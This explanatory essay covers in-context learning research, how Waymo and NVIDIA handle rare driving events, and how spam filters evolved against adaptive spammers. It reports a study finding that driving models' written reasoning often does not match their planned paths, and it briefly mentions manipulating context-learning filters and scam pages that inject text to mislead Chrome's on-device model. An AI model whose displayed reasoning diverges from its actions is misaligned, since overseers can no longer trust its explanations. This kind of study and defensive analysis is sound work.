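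However, some new tasks are further from the training tasks than others. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of training tasks from how widely they are spread, which it measures as an angle. Models trained on many tasks from a small region could solve new tasks from that region but failed on tasks far outside it. Solving those distant tasks required a training spread of about 120 degrees, and this threshold did not change with the model's depth or the number of dimensions. A service that learns as it runs may therefore still be able to learn only tasks close to those it was trained on.

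### What happens inside the model

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, proposes a mechanism for the behavior measured in the experiments so far. Suppose a model has to find *w* from examples and starts from *w* = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size *η*, changes *w* to *η* times the sum of *y<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* over the examples. The prediction for a new input *x* is then *η* times the sum of *y<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*·*x*). This means the model adds up the examples' answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one.

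Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines parts of its input, can compute a sum of this form, so one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent and several layers can carry out several. Von Oswald and colleagues reported strong evidence that transformers made only of attention layers learn this construction when trained on simple regression tasks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the models instead use a second-order method, which takes account of the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

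On either account, the model contains something like an optimizer, which improves a fit to the examples in the current input. This comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but it searches for a value of *w* that fits some numbers, which doesn't imply a preference about the world outside the input.

In other cases the model may not search at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the induction head, a mechanism in transformers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever came after it. Such copying would be enough to pass Chan and colleagues' test with two characters. In-context learning thus ranges from looking up an answer to running an optimization algorithm, and showing that a service learns from context does little to establish which it is doing.

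### Adaptation in a space of 10⁴⁰ tasks

The case closest to what safety researchers worry about is AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA controls a body in a simulated 3D world and has a first-person view. A computer generates the tasks by varying the terrain, objects, goal and rules, which gives more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. Some rules are partly or wholly hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them.

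AdA's training followed the pattern of 2016 on a far larger scale. The agent had up to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory until the task was over. With its weights frozen, AdA explored new hand-designed tasks, found solutions and then improved them, all about as quickly as trained human players.

Variety alone did not produce this ability. Most randomly generated tasks were too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so the team selected those at the edge of its abilities as training went on. Ordinary recurrent networks failed to adapt in this world, and success required a memory that could attend to specific past events. (Opponents are another possible source of tasks at the right level of difficulty.)

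The experiment is strong evidence that open-ended training can produce an agent that experiments and changes its strategy. It is weaker evidence about goals, because AdA received a description of each task's goal as part of its input and worked out for itself how the hidden rules allowed it to reach that goal.

### In-context learning can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2022 Omniglot experiment with bursty sequences only. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the original. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly faded as the model came to rely on stored labels. The training error kept falling throughout, so developers who watched only that number would not have noticed the decline.

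The result was surprising because the model could have solved the task by copying the label of a matching example, which every sequence contained. Singh and colleagues suggested that matching by attention is always slightly imprecise, so training continues to favour exact answers stored in the weights. Using more characters or a moderately long-tailed distribution delayed the fading. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, at least over the lengths they tested, but models trained with the penalty stored little or nothing in their weights.

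Researchers have since proposed fuller explanations. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews a theory in which learning from context is at first more accurate for rare classes, until the model has seen enough examples of a class for storage to become more accurate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy the model ends up using is a hybrid that draws on the context as well as what is stored in the weights. The hybrid competes with in-context learning but shares components with it, and in their experiments in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time.

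Raventós and colleagues had seen a related pattern below their threshold. Their smaller models first moved towards ridge regression and later turned back towards recall. The time before they turned back grew roughly in proportion to *M* to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Well above the threshold, the models never turned back, even with four times the usual training. Fading is therefore expected when a model can memorise all its training cases, and the Omniglot experiments had few enough cases for that.

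Long training on a limited set of cases can turn a model that learned from context into one that mostly relies on what it stored during training, which is mildly reassuring for a service with steady inputs. But developers often use weight decay, which works against this shift, and Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, which clearly retain both abilities.

### Could a mail filter become a learner?

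In a control that resembles an ordinary mail filter, Kirsch and colleagues gave a simple network one image at a time, with no other examples from the same task. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, and it never generalized to new ones. A filter that scores each message without seeing anything else has no way to learn as it runs, even if the mail becomes more varied, so developers would have reason to use a larger network or retrain it more often.

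A spam filter could learn as it runs if developers trained a transformer on the mail of 100,000 people and included each person's last 50 decisions about what counts as spam in the input. People disagree about whether newsletters are spam, so the right answer for the same message depends on the user. Each user is in effect a separate task, and their past decisions are examples of it. These conditions are close to those under which Kirsch and colleagues' models began to learn. The service would still only filter mail, and its developers might not have intended to build a model that learns.

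It is uncertain how readily this would happen. The experimenters generated thousands of tasks, designed so that the same input needed different answers. Users mostly agree on what is spam, so there is much less to learn from each user's decisions. The thresholds of 8,192 and about 16,000 tasks also can't be applied to mail, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in natural data. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for language. But a developer who builds a filter from an existing language model starts with a model that already learns in context, however uniform the mail is.

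Even then, learning doesn't imply a goal. On the two-armed machine, the rule "pull the same arm again if it paid, otherwise switch" needs one bit of memory and earns about 59 over 100 pulls, more than half of the possible improvement over random play. It adapts to every new machine without comparing plans or representing reward as something to maximize. A network could likewise pass the eleven-armed experiment with the stored rule "pull the informative arm, then the arm it points to", although planning could also produce this behaviour.

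The more immediate problem is that a filter that learns from context is harder to test. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same message, so a tester can check it message by message. When a filter learns from context, its answer also depends on what it has seen before, so a tester would have to check it after many different histories. Someone who controls part of that history could influence the filter's decisions without changing its weights. Operators can limit the problem by clearing the memory often, as Duan and colleagues did between tasks, but the filter then loses what it had learned about the user.

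## Can the rare events of driving be learned in advance?

A model that learns as it runs needs examples or feedback, and a self-driving taxi seldom gets either in time. If a mattress falls off the lorry ahead, the taxi has a second or two and one attempt, so its developers want it to have learned the right response in training. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of rare things that can happen on a road, and not from deliberate attacks, since other drivers don't probe the car for weaknesses the way a spammer probes a filter.

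### How much is still unseen?

We knew that the mail filter faced 10,000 unusual kinds of message because we invented the example. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of event that happen on roads, but the Good-Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, doesn't need one. It puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of all events seen. If a fleet of cars has recorded 1,000,000 events, and 200 kinds appear in the record only once, that chance is about 0.02%. About 200 of the next million events will then be of kinds missing from the first million.

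This works because the next event is comparable to one picked at random from the record. Of the million recorded events, 200 are the only examples of their kind, so a randomly picked event has a 200 in a million chance of being of a kind found nowhere else in the record. The next event has about the same chance of being new.

The estimate assumes that next month's roads resemble last month's, so it fails when a company expands into a snowier city. It also depends on how finely developers divide events into kinds, just as *N* does in the toy model of search. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume could count as a new kind of event or as another pedestrian. A new kind of event also needn't lead to a mistake. A car with a stored rule to brake for any large object in its lane can brake for an elephant even if its training data contains no elephants.

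Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that driving cars, waiting for failures and fixing each one might not make them safe, because of the shape of the tail. The table compares two imaginary roads. On both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles, and developers perfectly fix every kind of surprise that occurs in the first 10 million miles.

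| | Short list of surprises | Heavy tail of surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Surprises in the first 10 million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 99 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 2 billion | about 101,000 |

With the heavy tail, a hundred fixes improve safety by 1%, and halving the rate of surprises would take almost 700 million miles. Developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell whether they face such a tail. If 99 of the last 100 surprises were the only ones of their kind, the next will almost certainly be new as well.

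The table assumes that each fix repairs only one kind of surprise. If each fix also repaired a random 100 of the 10,000 kinds, the hundred fixes would remove about 63% of the danger. How widely each fix generalizes therefore matters more than how many fixes there are. Koopman accepted that generalizing from recorded events to whole classes of situations would help, but he thought a car must also detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe while it has no good response.

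Even if a car handled rare events well, it would take a great many miles to show it. If the true rate of some harm is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without it is about *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *pn* is 3. So after *n* miles without the harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate is no higher. In practice the evidence is weaker, because the company updates the software along the way and the miles are split among different versions.

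### How Waymo's car handles a rare scene

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its system in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Two networks process the scene in parallel. The sensor fusion encoder combines input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It outputs a list of objects with their positions and learned descriptions, fast enough for split-second reactions. The driving VLM, a vision-language model that handles both images and text, is slower. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then tuned it on driving data, so that general knowledge about the world could help with scenes that rarely appear in driving logs.

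Both networks feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate validation layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lane beside it is clear, the fast encoder finds room to pass. The VLM can add a signal that the scene is dangerous, and the decoder can choose another route or turn the car round. This requires no handwritten rule about fires and hardly any examples of them in the driving logs.

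The VLM doesn't steer the car. Waymo's August post calls such models "too slow for real-time control" and weak at judging space, and refers to their output as hints. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter. A language model produces its reasoning a piece at a time, which makes the delay long and hard to predict.

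Reasoning can therefore help with only some rare events. When an officer is waving traffic around a crash, the car can usually slow down and take a few seconds to work out what to do. But if a child on an unusual kind of scooter runs out between parked cars, it has to react immediately, using what it learned in training. Stopping often gives the car more time, though it is much less safe on a freeway.

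Waymo also shifts work from slow computation to fast computation by training large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then training small "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the teacher does heavy computation during development so that the deployed student can do less. The student stores as heuristics some of what looks like reasoning in the teacher.

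### Inventing events that the fleet has never met

Simulation is the other way to expose a driving system to rare events before it meets them on the road. Waymo built its main simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on an enormous variety of video. Engineers can type a description, rearrange the road or change the weather, and the simulator produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. A simulator trained only on the fleet's recordings would have had little data for generating these scenes.

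In Koopman's terms, simulation makes each fix cover more situations. One real near miss can become thousands of variations with different speeds, positions and lighting. Waymo runs these in a closed loop, meaning the simulated traffic reacts to what the car does. In a replay of a recording, the vehicle behind would move as it did originally even if the car braked hard.

Simulation doesn't fully answer his argument, though, because a person or a model still has to come up with the event. Even if the simulation includes a kind of event, the car may not handle it. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo issued a recall because one of its taxis drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo itself ranks real driving above simulation, and says in both of its posts that fully autonomous miles have no substitute, because the car's own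 driving produces situations that neither simulators nor human test drivers reproduce.

### Does the reasoning do the driving?

Waymo hasn't published a test of its car with and without the VLM, but NVIDIA has published something close to one for its own driving system. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, then plans a path for about the next six seconds. A language model writes the explanation, and a smaller network uses it and the camera images to produce the path. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, so writing a sentence or two can be fast enough for a car.

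NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. To teach its driving model to reason, the company assembled 700,000 video clips with explanations that link each driving decision to a visible cause. For example, an explanation might say that the car slowed because a cyclist was entering the lane. An automatic system wrote many of the explanations.

The main comparison used three versions of a small model, all fine-tuned on the same clips. Each version proposed six paths, and the researchers measured the average distance between the best of the six and the human driver's path. On a set of difficult scenes, the version that only planned paths was off by 0.994 metres over six seconds. A version that also briefly named its manoeuvre was off by 0.928 metres, and one that gave full explanations was off by 0.868 metres. The full explanations reduced the error by about 5% on ordinary scenes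 and 12% on difficult ones. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most in the tail, although about half of the gain on difficult scenes came from naming the manoeuvre, which involves hardly any reasoning.

A path close to a human's isn't necessarily safe, so NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3% of scenes, a difference of about one scene and well within the margins of error. The model drove an average of 0.87 km between at-fault failures, including departures from the road, compared with 0.86 km without reasoning. The other vehicles followed recorded paths and didn't react to the car. The simulation is decent evidence that the model with reasoning stays on the road better, but weak evidence about collisions.

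NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations. When it rewarded only good explanations, their score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases where the path matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%, and the model drove slightly worse. Adding a reward for agreement between path and explanation raised the match to 85%. A further reward for safety reduced the rate of close encounters in this test from 6.2% to 3.7%, the largest safety gain in the series, without improving the explanations.

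*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) tests whether the path a model plans matches its written explanation. The dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 unusual scenes recorded over two years, including accidents, closed roads, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each scene has footage from six cameras and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck. On a scale of 0 to 10, a path that crashes scores 0, a sensible path that ignores the instruction scores 4, one at the wrong speed scores 7 and one like an expert's scores 10, with deductions for jerky or winding driving. A separate program extracts the steering and speed changes from the model's explanation and compares them with the planned path.

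The ten models carried out all of their stated actions in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2, a successor to the NVIDIA model, planned the best paths, with an average score of 5.06, but fully followed its explanation in only 14% of scenes. NVIDIA's training to make driving match explanations may not carry over well to unusual scenes, although the two tests measure agreement differently, and requiring every action to match is strict.

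Wagner and colleagues had a simple program carry out the actions each model stated in its explanation, in place of the model's own path. Eight of the ten models improved. The exceptions were the two strongest planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose own paths were better than those the program produced from their explanations.

In the most telling experiment, removing the explanations changed Alpamayo 2's score from 5.06 to 5.10 and Alpamayo 1.5's from 4.69 to 4.81. Of the four models tested, only OneVL did worse, by just 0.06. Making the Alpamayo models' explanations nonsensical made their paths only moderately worse. The planner evidently got most of the information it needed directly from the images.

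Three of the four driving models with reasoning scored higher than all three models without it, so something about them helps in rare scenes. This might be the language model's general knowledge, or the training on explanations, which could improve the stored responses even if the car writes nothing as it drives. It could also be computation that the text doesn't reflect. The test has a weakness, since nothing in a scene reacts to the planned path, but it is still good evidence that a driving model can be designed to reason and yet drive mostly without the reasoning it displays.

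### The record on the road

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

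The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records for ordinary cars on surface streets, which Waymo reweights to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injuries would still be about 74%.

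Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A true average of nearly 9 could produce a count of 3 by chance, but even that would be a reduction of about 85%. These are the company's own calculations, but the crash reports are public, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed.

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it isn't yet strong evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would let us be 95% confident only that the rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average for human drivers. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars drive.

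### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

A driving system can perform well on average and still fail repeatedly in particular situations. School buses are the best-documented example. Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a bus that is picking up or dropping off children on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026). This rule is simple and doesn't have to be discovered from data.

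On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that scale, an event that an ordinary motorist might meet a few times a year happens to the fleet every day.

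Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. On 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

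The Board hasn't yet determined the probable cause. But on these facts the software did roughly what Koopman recommended when it stopped at a doubtful scene and called for help, and the help it received was wrong. How well this approach handles rare events depends on how well the people respond. They can also be overwhelmed if many cars need them at once, as happened in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025.

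In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays.

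Human drivers don't set a high standard here. Education Week cites an estimate that they illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer is confident that its cars do better. We can't compare the rates, because neither that estimate nor the count of roughly two dozen Austin incidents by January 2026 includes the buses that drivers stopped for correctly. None of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, so they add nothing to the crash figures, however dangerous they were.

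These failures don't fit the usual picture of the long tail, because a stopped school bus is a familiar kind of event. Waymo must have known about the problem after the first few incidents, and the Good-Turing estimate would count the event as seen. But the angle, the type of road, the other traffic and the state of the signals vary, and a fix for one combination evidently didn't cover the others.

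The same pattern occurred with freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled its cars earlier in 2026 because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into these zones. It resumed freeway service in the summer, but Engadget reports that three cars then entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions. The state called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo from its freeways in November.

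Another car tried to overtake a police vehicle that was weaving slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan recalls being baffled when he first met this manoeuvre as a driver, but he worked out that an officer with flashing lights probably didn't want to be overtaken. He had no stored rule for the situation and needed only a moment's thought about what the officer wanted. Reasoning at run time is supposed to let a driving system make the same kind of inference.

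Waymo issued two more recalls that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. The second came after a collision in which the car followed an officer's directions, and the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Three months earlier, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that calls for a vision-language model. In the collision, the model may have misread the officer, or the car may have interpreted the signal correctly and then failed to retain it, or to reassess it when the view changed.

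### Which part made the difference?

Waymo says it added a language model because of rare scenes, and NVIDIA gives the same reason for its explanations. The long tail has therefore led developers towards run-time reasoning, as one would expect from Hubinger and colleagues' argument. But engineers added that reasoning deliberately, and nobody has shown that varied training data caused a driving network to develop a planner unprompted.

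Most of the improvement in average safety seems to have come from sensors, driving data and simulation, and reasoning seems to be a late addition for a small share of scenes. Waymo's earlier study of 56.7 million miles, which ended in January 2025, already found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer that caused injuries at intersections. With nearly five times the mileage, the figures are 93% and 96%. Waymo had published a driving model built on Gemini in 2024, but Understanding AI describes it as a research prototype that was too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning for commercial use. The timing is suggestive at best, because Waymo's posts don't say when it added the VLM to its taxis.

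Common events dominate those averages, so they can't show how much reasoning helps with rare ones. A better test would run the same rare scenes with the VLM on and off and count the errors in each case. The closest public evidence, from NVIDIA and from Wagner and colleagues, suggests that reasoning helps more during training than during driving. When neither the stored responses nor the reasoning could handle closed lanes, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country while it worked on a fix.

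## How did spammers change the spam filter?

Spam changes when filters improve, unlike a mattress on a freeway, which doesn't change shape when Waymo's cars learn to avoid it. Mail services have faced adaptive adversaries for more than twenty years, long enough to show how such opponents affect a narrow service.

### From rules to word counts

Early filters relied on hand-written rules. A programmer noticed that a lot of spam began with "Dear Friend" and wrote a line of code to catch it. Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes the roughly six months he spent on rules like this. Searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. Whenever spammers dropped a phrase, someone also had to notice and write a new rule.

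Graham switched to counting how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts, he calculated how likely a message containing each word was to be spam. He doubled the counts from legitimate mail to make false positives rarer. Words that appeared only in spam got a probability of 0.99, and words that appeared only in legitimate mail got 0.01. For each new message, the program picked the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined those probabilities using Bayes' rule. The method is called naive Bayes because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word appears independently of the others. In an interview with USENIX, Graham said he hadn't invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

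The calculation is simplest with log-odds. If a word's spam probability is *p*, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is positive for suspicious words and negative for innocent ones. Under the naive assumption, and if spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the filter can add up the words' log-odds. The probabilities below come from Graham's data, but the message is invented.

| Word | Spam probability | Log-odds | Running total | Probability that the message is spam |
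|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality | 0.892 | +2.11 | 2.11 | 89.2% |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.79 | 3.90 | 98.0% |
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.54 | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| perl | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.85 | 70.0% |

Graham treated anything above 90% as spam, so the first three words would send the message to the spam folder, but adding the fourth would keep it out. Perl is a programming language, and the word was a strong sign of legitimate mail for him. One advertisement got past his filter by chance because it contained "perl", "python" and the surname of one of his friends.

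Spammers can produce the same effect on purpose by padding a message with innocent words. The naive assumption makes this possible, because the filter combines the words' scores without checking whether the words belong together. Limiting the count to fifteen words helps a little, since mildly innocent words never make the list. But if all fifteen words score either 0.99 or 0.01, the majority decides the result, so eight innocent words outweigh seven guilty ones.

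Graham's main defence was to give each user a separate filter, trained on that user's mail. "Perl" would be neutral in most people's filters, so a spammer wouldn't know which words to add. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an early reply to his essay, predicted that personalization wouldn't work. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* describes one case in which it did, with a filter that went from 95% accuracy after a day to nearly 99% after two months. Graham also suggested counting pairs of words. "Offers" had a spam probability of 0.96 in his data, but he expected "special offers" to reach 0.99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", to fall to 0.1 or less.

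Spammers also misspelled words that the filter associated with spam. Graham's program gave any word it had not seen before a spam probability of 0.4, so a new misspelling replaced strong evidence of spam with almost none. Once users had marked enough of these messages as spam, the misspelling became stronger evidence than the ordinary word, because hardly any legitimate sender used it. The filter adapted by updating its word counts, without a model of what the spammer was trying to do.

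### Evidence outside the text

Spammers can also evade a word-counting filter by putting the sales pitch in a picture, so the filter receives pixels instead of words it can count. Developers then have to add software that extracts the text or train a model to recognize the pictures. Clean Email's *Traditional Anti‑Spam Filters in the Era of AI Spam* credits Gmail's neural networks with detecting such spam, but it is a vendor's account and gives no measurements.

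Every message has headers, lines that most readers never see, which record the servers it passed through and the software that sent it. Graham's program counted the words in headers along with the rest, and he guessed that spammers would find it harder to make their headers look innocent than their text. If the message in the table came from a server with a spam probability of 0.95, this would add 2.94 to the total and bring its spam probability back up to 97.8%, despite the word "perl".

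Mail services developed this into sender reputation, a record of how an address or server has behaved. If the service can verify senders' identities, a spammer who rewrites the text keeps the same bad reputation, and has to find new servers or hijack someone else's to escape it. Reputation is much less useful for judging newcomers. Old friends sometimes write from new addresses, so Graham thought a filter shouldn't be especially strict with unknown senders.

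He also thought filters could defeat spam without catching all of it. By his estimate, spam got at most 15 replies per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. If filters stopped 99.5% of spam, a spammer would need to send more than 13 million messages to get one reply. But sending messages cost almost nothing, so spammers could partly compensate by sending more.

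### How RETVec handles misspellings

By 2023 the Gmail spam classifier included a transformer, which can use the order and context of words as well as their frequency. A transformer works on numbers, so the text has to be converted first. Many systems do this with a table that lists a set of numbers for every known word or word fragment. A misspelled word may be missing from the table, or may be split into fragments that look nothing like the original word. In 2023 Google wrote that spammers were exploiting this weakness with invisible characters and with homoglyphs, which look like ordinary letters but have different codes, and that they were still stuffing messages with extra keywords.

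*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's replacement for the table. RETVec takes each character's number in Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, and writes it as 24 binary digits. It uses up to 16 characters per word, so every word becomes a string of 384 zeros and ones. RETVec can therefore encode any word without a vocabulary.

These codes don't reflect what characters look like. The letter "o" is number 111 and the digit "0" is number 48. Their codes differ in six places, while the codes for "o" and "n" differ in only one. Deleting the first letter of a word also shifts all the others, which can change much of the string.

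A small neural network with about 230,000 weights deals with this problem by converting the 384 digits into 256 numbers, which act as coordinates for the word. To train it, Bursztein and colleagues collected 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and added nearly 9 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with random deletions, insertions, substitutions or swapped letters. Training adjusted the weights to move versions of the same word closer together and different words farther apart. As a result, even a new misspelling usually lands near the intended word, so the classifier can apply what it has learned about that word.

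Classifiers using RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy on four public collections of text, compared with 87.1% for the best alternative, though RETVec wasn't the best on the two English-only collections. Its advantage was much larger on misspelled text. When one word in five contained a typo, Bursztein and colleagues report, it was up to 15% more resilient.

When Google put RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier, detection improved by 38%, false positives fell by 19.4%, and the model's use of Google's AI processors fell by 83%. The detection figure can't refer to all spam, because Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google manager Andy Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that missed spam also fell by nearly 18%. If both percentages describe the same set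 of spam messages, the classifier went from catching about 32% of them to about 44%. Those rates would be plausible if Google tested it on difficult mail that other defences had missed, but Google didn't explain the baseline.

RETVec is a fixed defense against spammers who adapt. It converts a given word to the same 256 numbers every time, without reasoning about spammers. Its developers could prepare for misspellings they had never seen because a misspelling has to stay readable to the victim, which limits how far it can stray from the original. Spammers have much more freedom when they reword a sentence than when they misspell a word.

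### Spam with correct spelling

Language models make it easy to reword spam. They also spell correctly, so protecting a filter against misspellings doesn't help much against spam they write. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation, alleging that the operation had used Google's Gemini model to help build spam messages, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026).

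*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of machine-written spam. It covers hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody could be certain which emails a language model had written, but almost none of those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have been machine-written. The older emails therefore showed how often a detector mistook human writing for machine writing. If a detector flagged 1% of the old emails and half of the new ones, for example, false alarms could explain only a small part of the increase.

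Hao and colleagues calibrated three detectors this way and also tested them on emails they generated with language models. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, where a criminal writes to a particular employee, often to ask for a bank transfer. These figures cover only mail that Barracuda caught, so they don't show how much of the spam that got through was machine-written. The calibration would also be less reliable if people had started to write more like language models.

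Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that AI-written spam was more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written spam, but was no more urgent. Some emails were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. Constant rewording makes blocking exact copies of earlier spam less useful, but it doesn't change the sending server or the linked site.

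Personalization may be a bigger change than better prose. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a program that searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and wrote each of them a tailored phishing email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model had written them, so the gain came from knowing about the target. A personal message can also contain the innocent words that Graham expected spammers not to know.

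### Following the link

Graham predicted that good filters would eventually reduce spam to a friendly line and a web link. The deception would then be on the page behind the link. A browser can warn people about pages on a list of dangerous addresses, but the list takes time to update. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) wrote in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes. If the average were ten minutes and lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, a list that took half an hour to add new sites would miss 95% of them. A slow list could still help, because the few sites that lasted longer might account for many of the victims. Some sites also show a harmless page to the programs that search for scams.

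In May 2025 Google responded by adding a language model to Chrome for users who had turned on its Enhanced Protection mode. When a page does something typical of a fake technical-support warning, such as trying to take over the keyboard, Chrome runs the page's contents through Gemini Nano, a small model on the user's computer, to extract signs of danger, such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome then sends these to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which combines them with other evidence to decide whether to warn the user.

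This makes it possible to judge a site that isn't on any list, at the moment the victim sees it. Bawa and colleagues also expected language models to adapt to new tactics more quickly. But they acknowledged a new weakness, since a scammer might put text on the page that manipulates the model. Safe Browsing also uses other evidence to make the final decision, so misleading the model may not be enough to avoid a warning.

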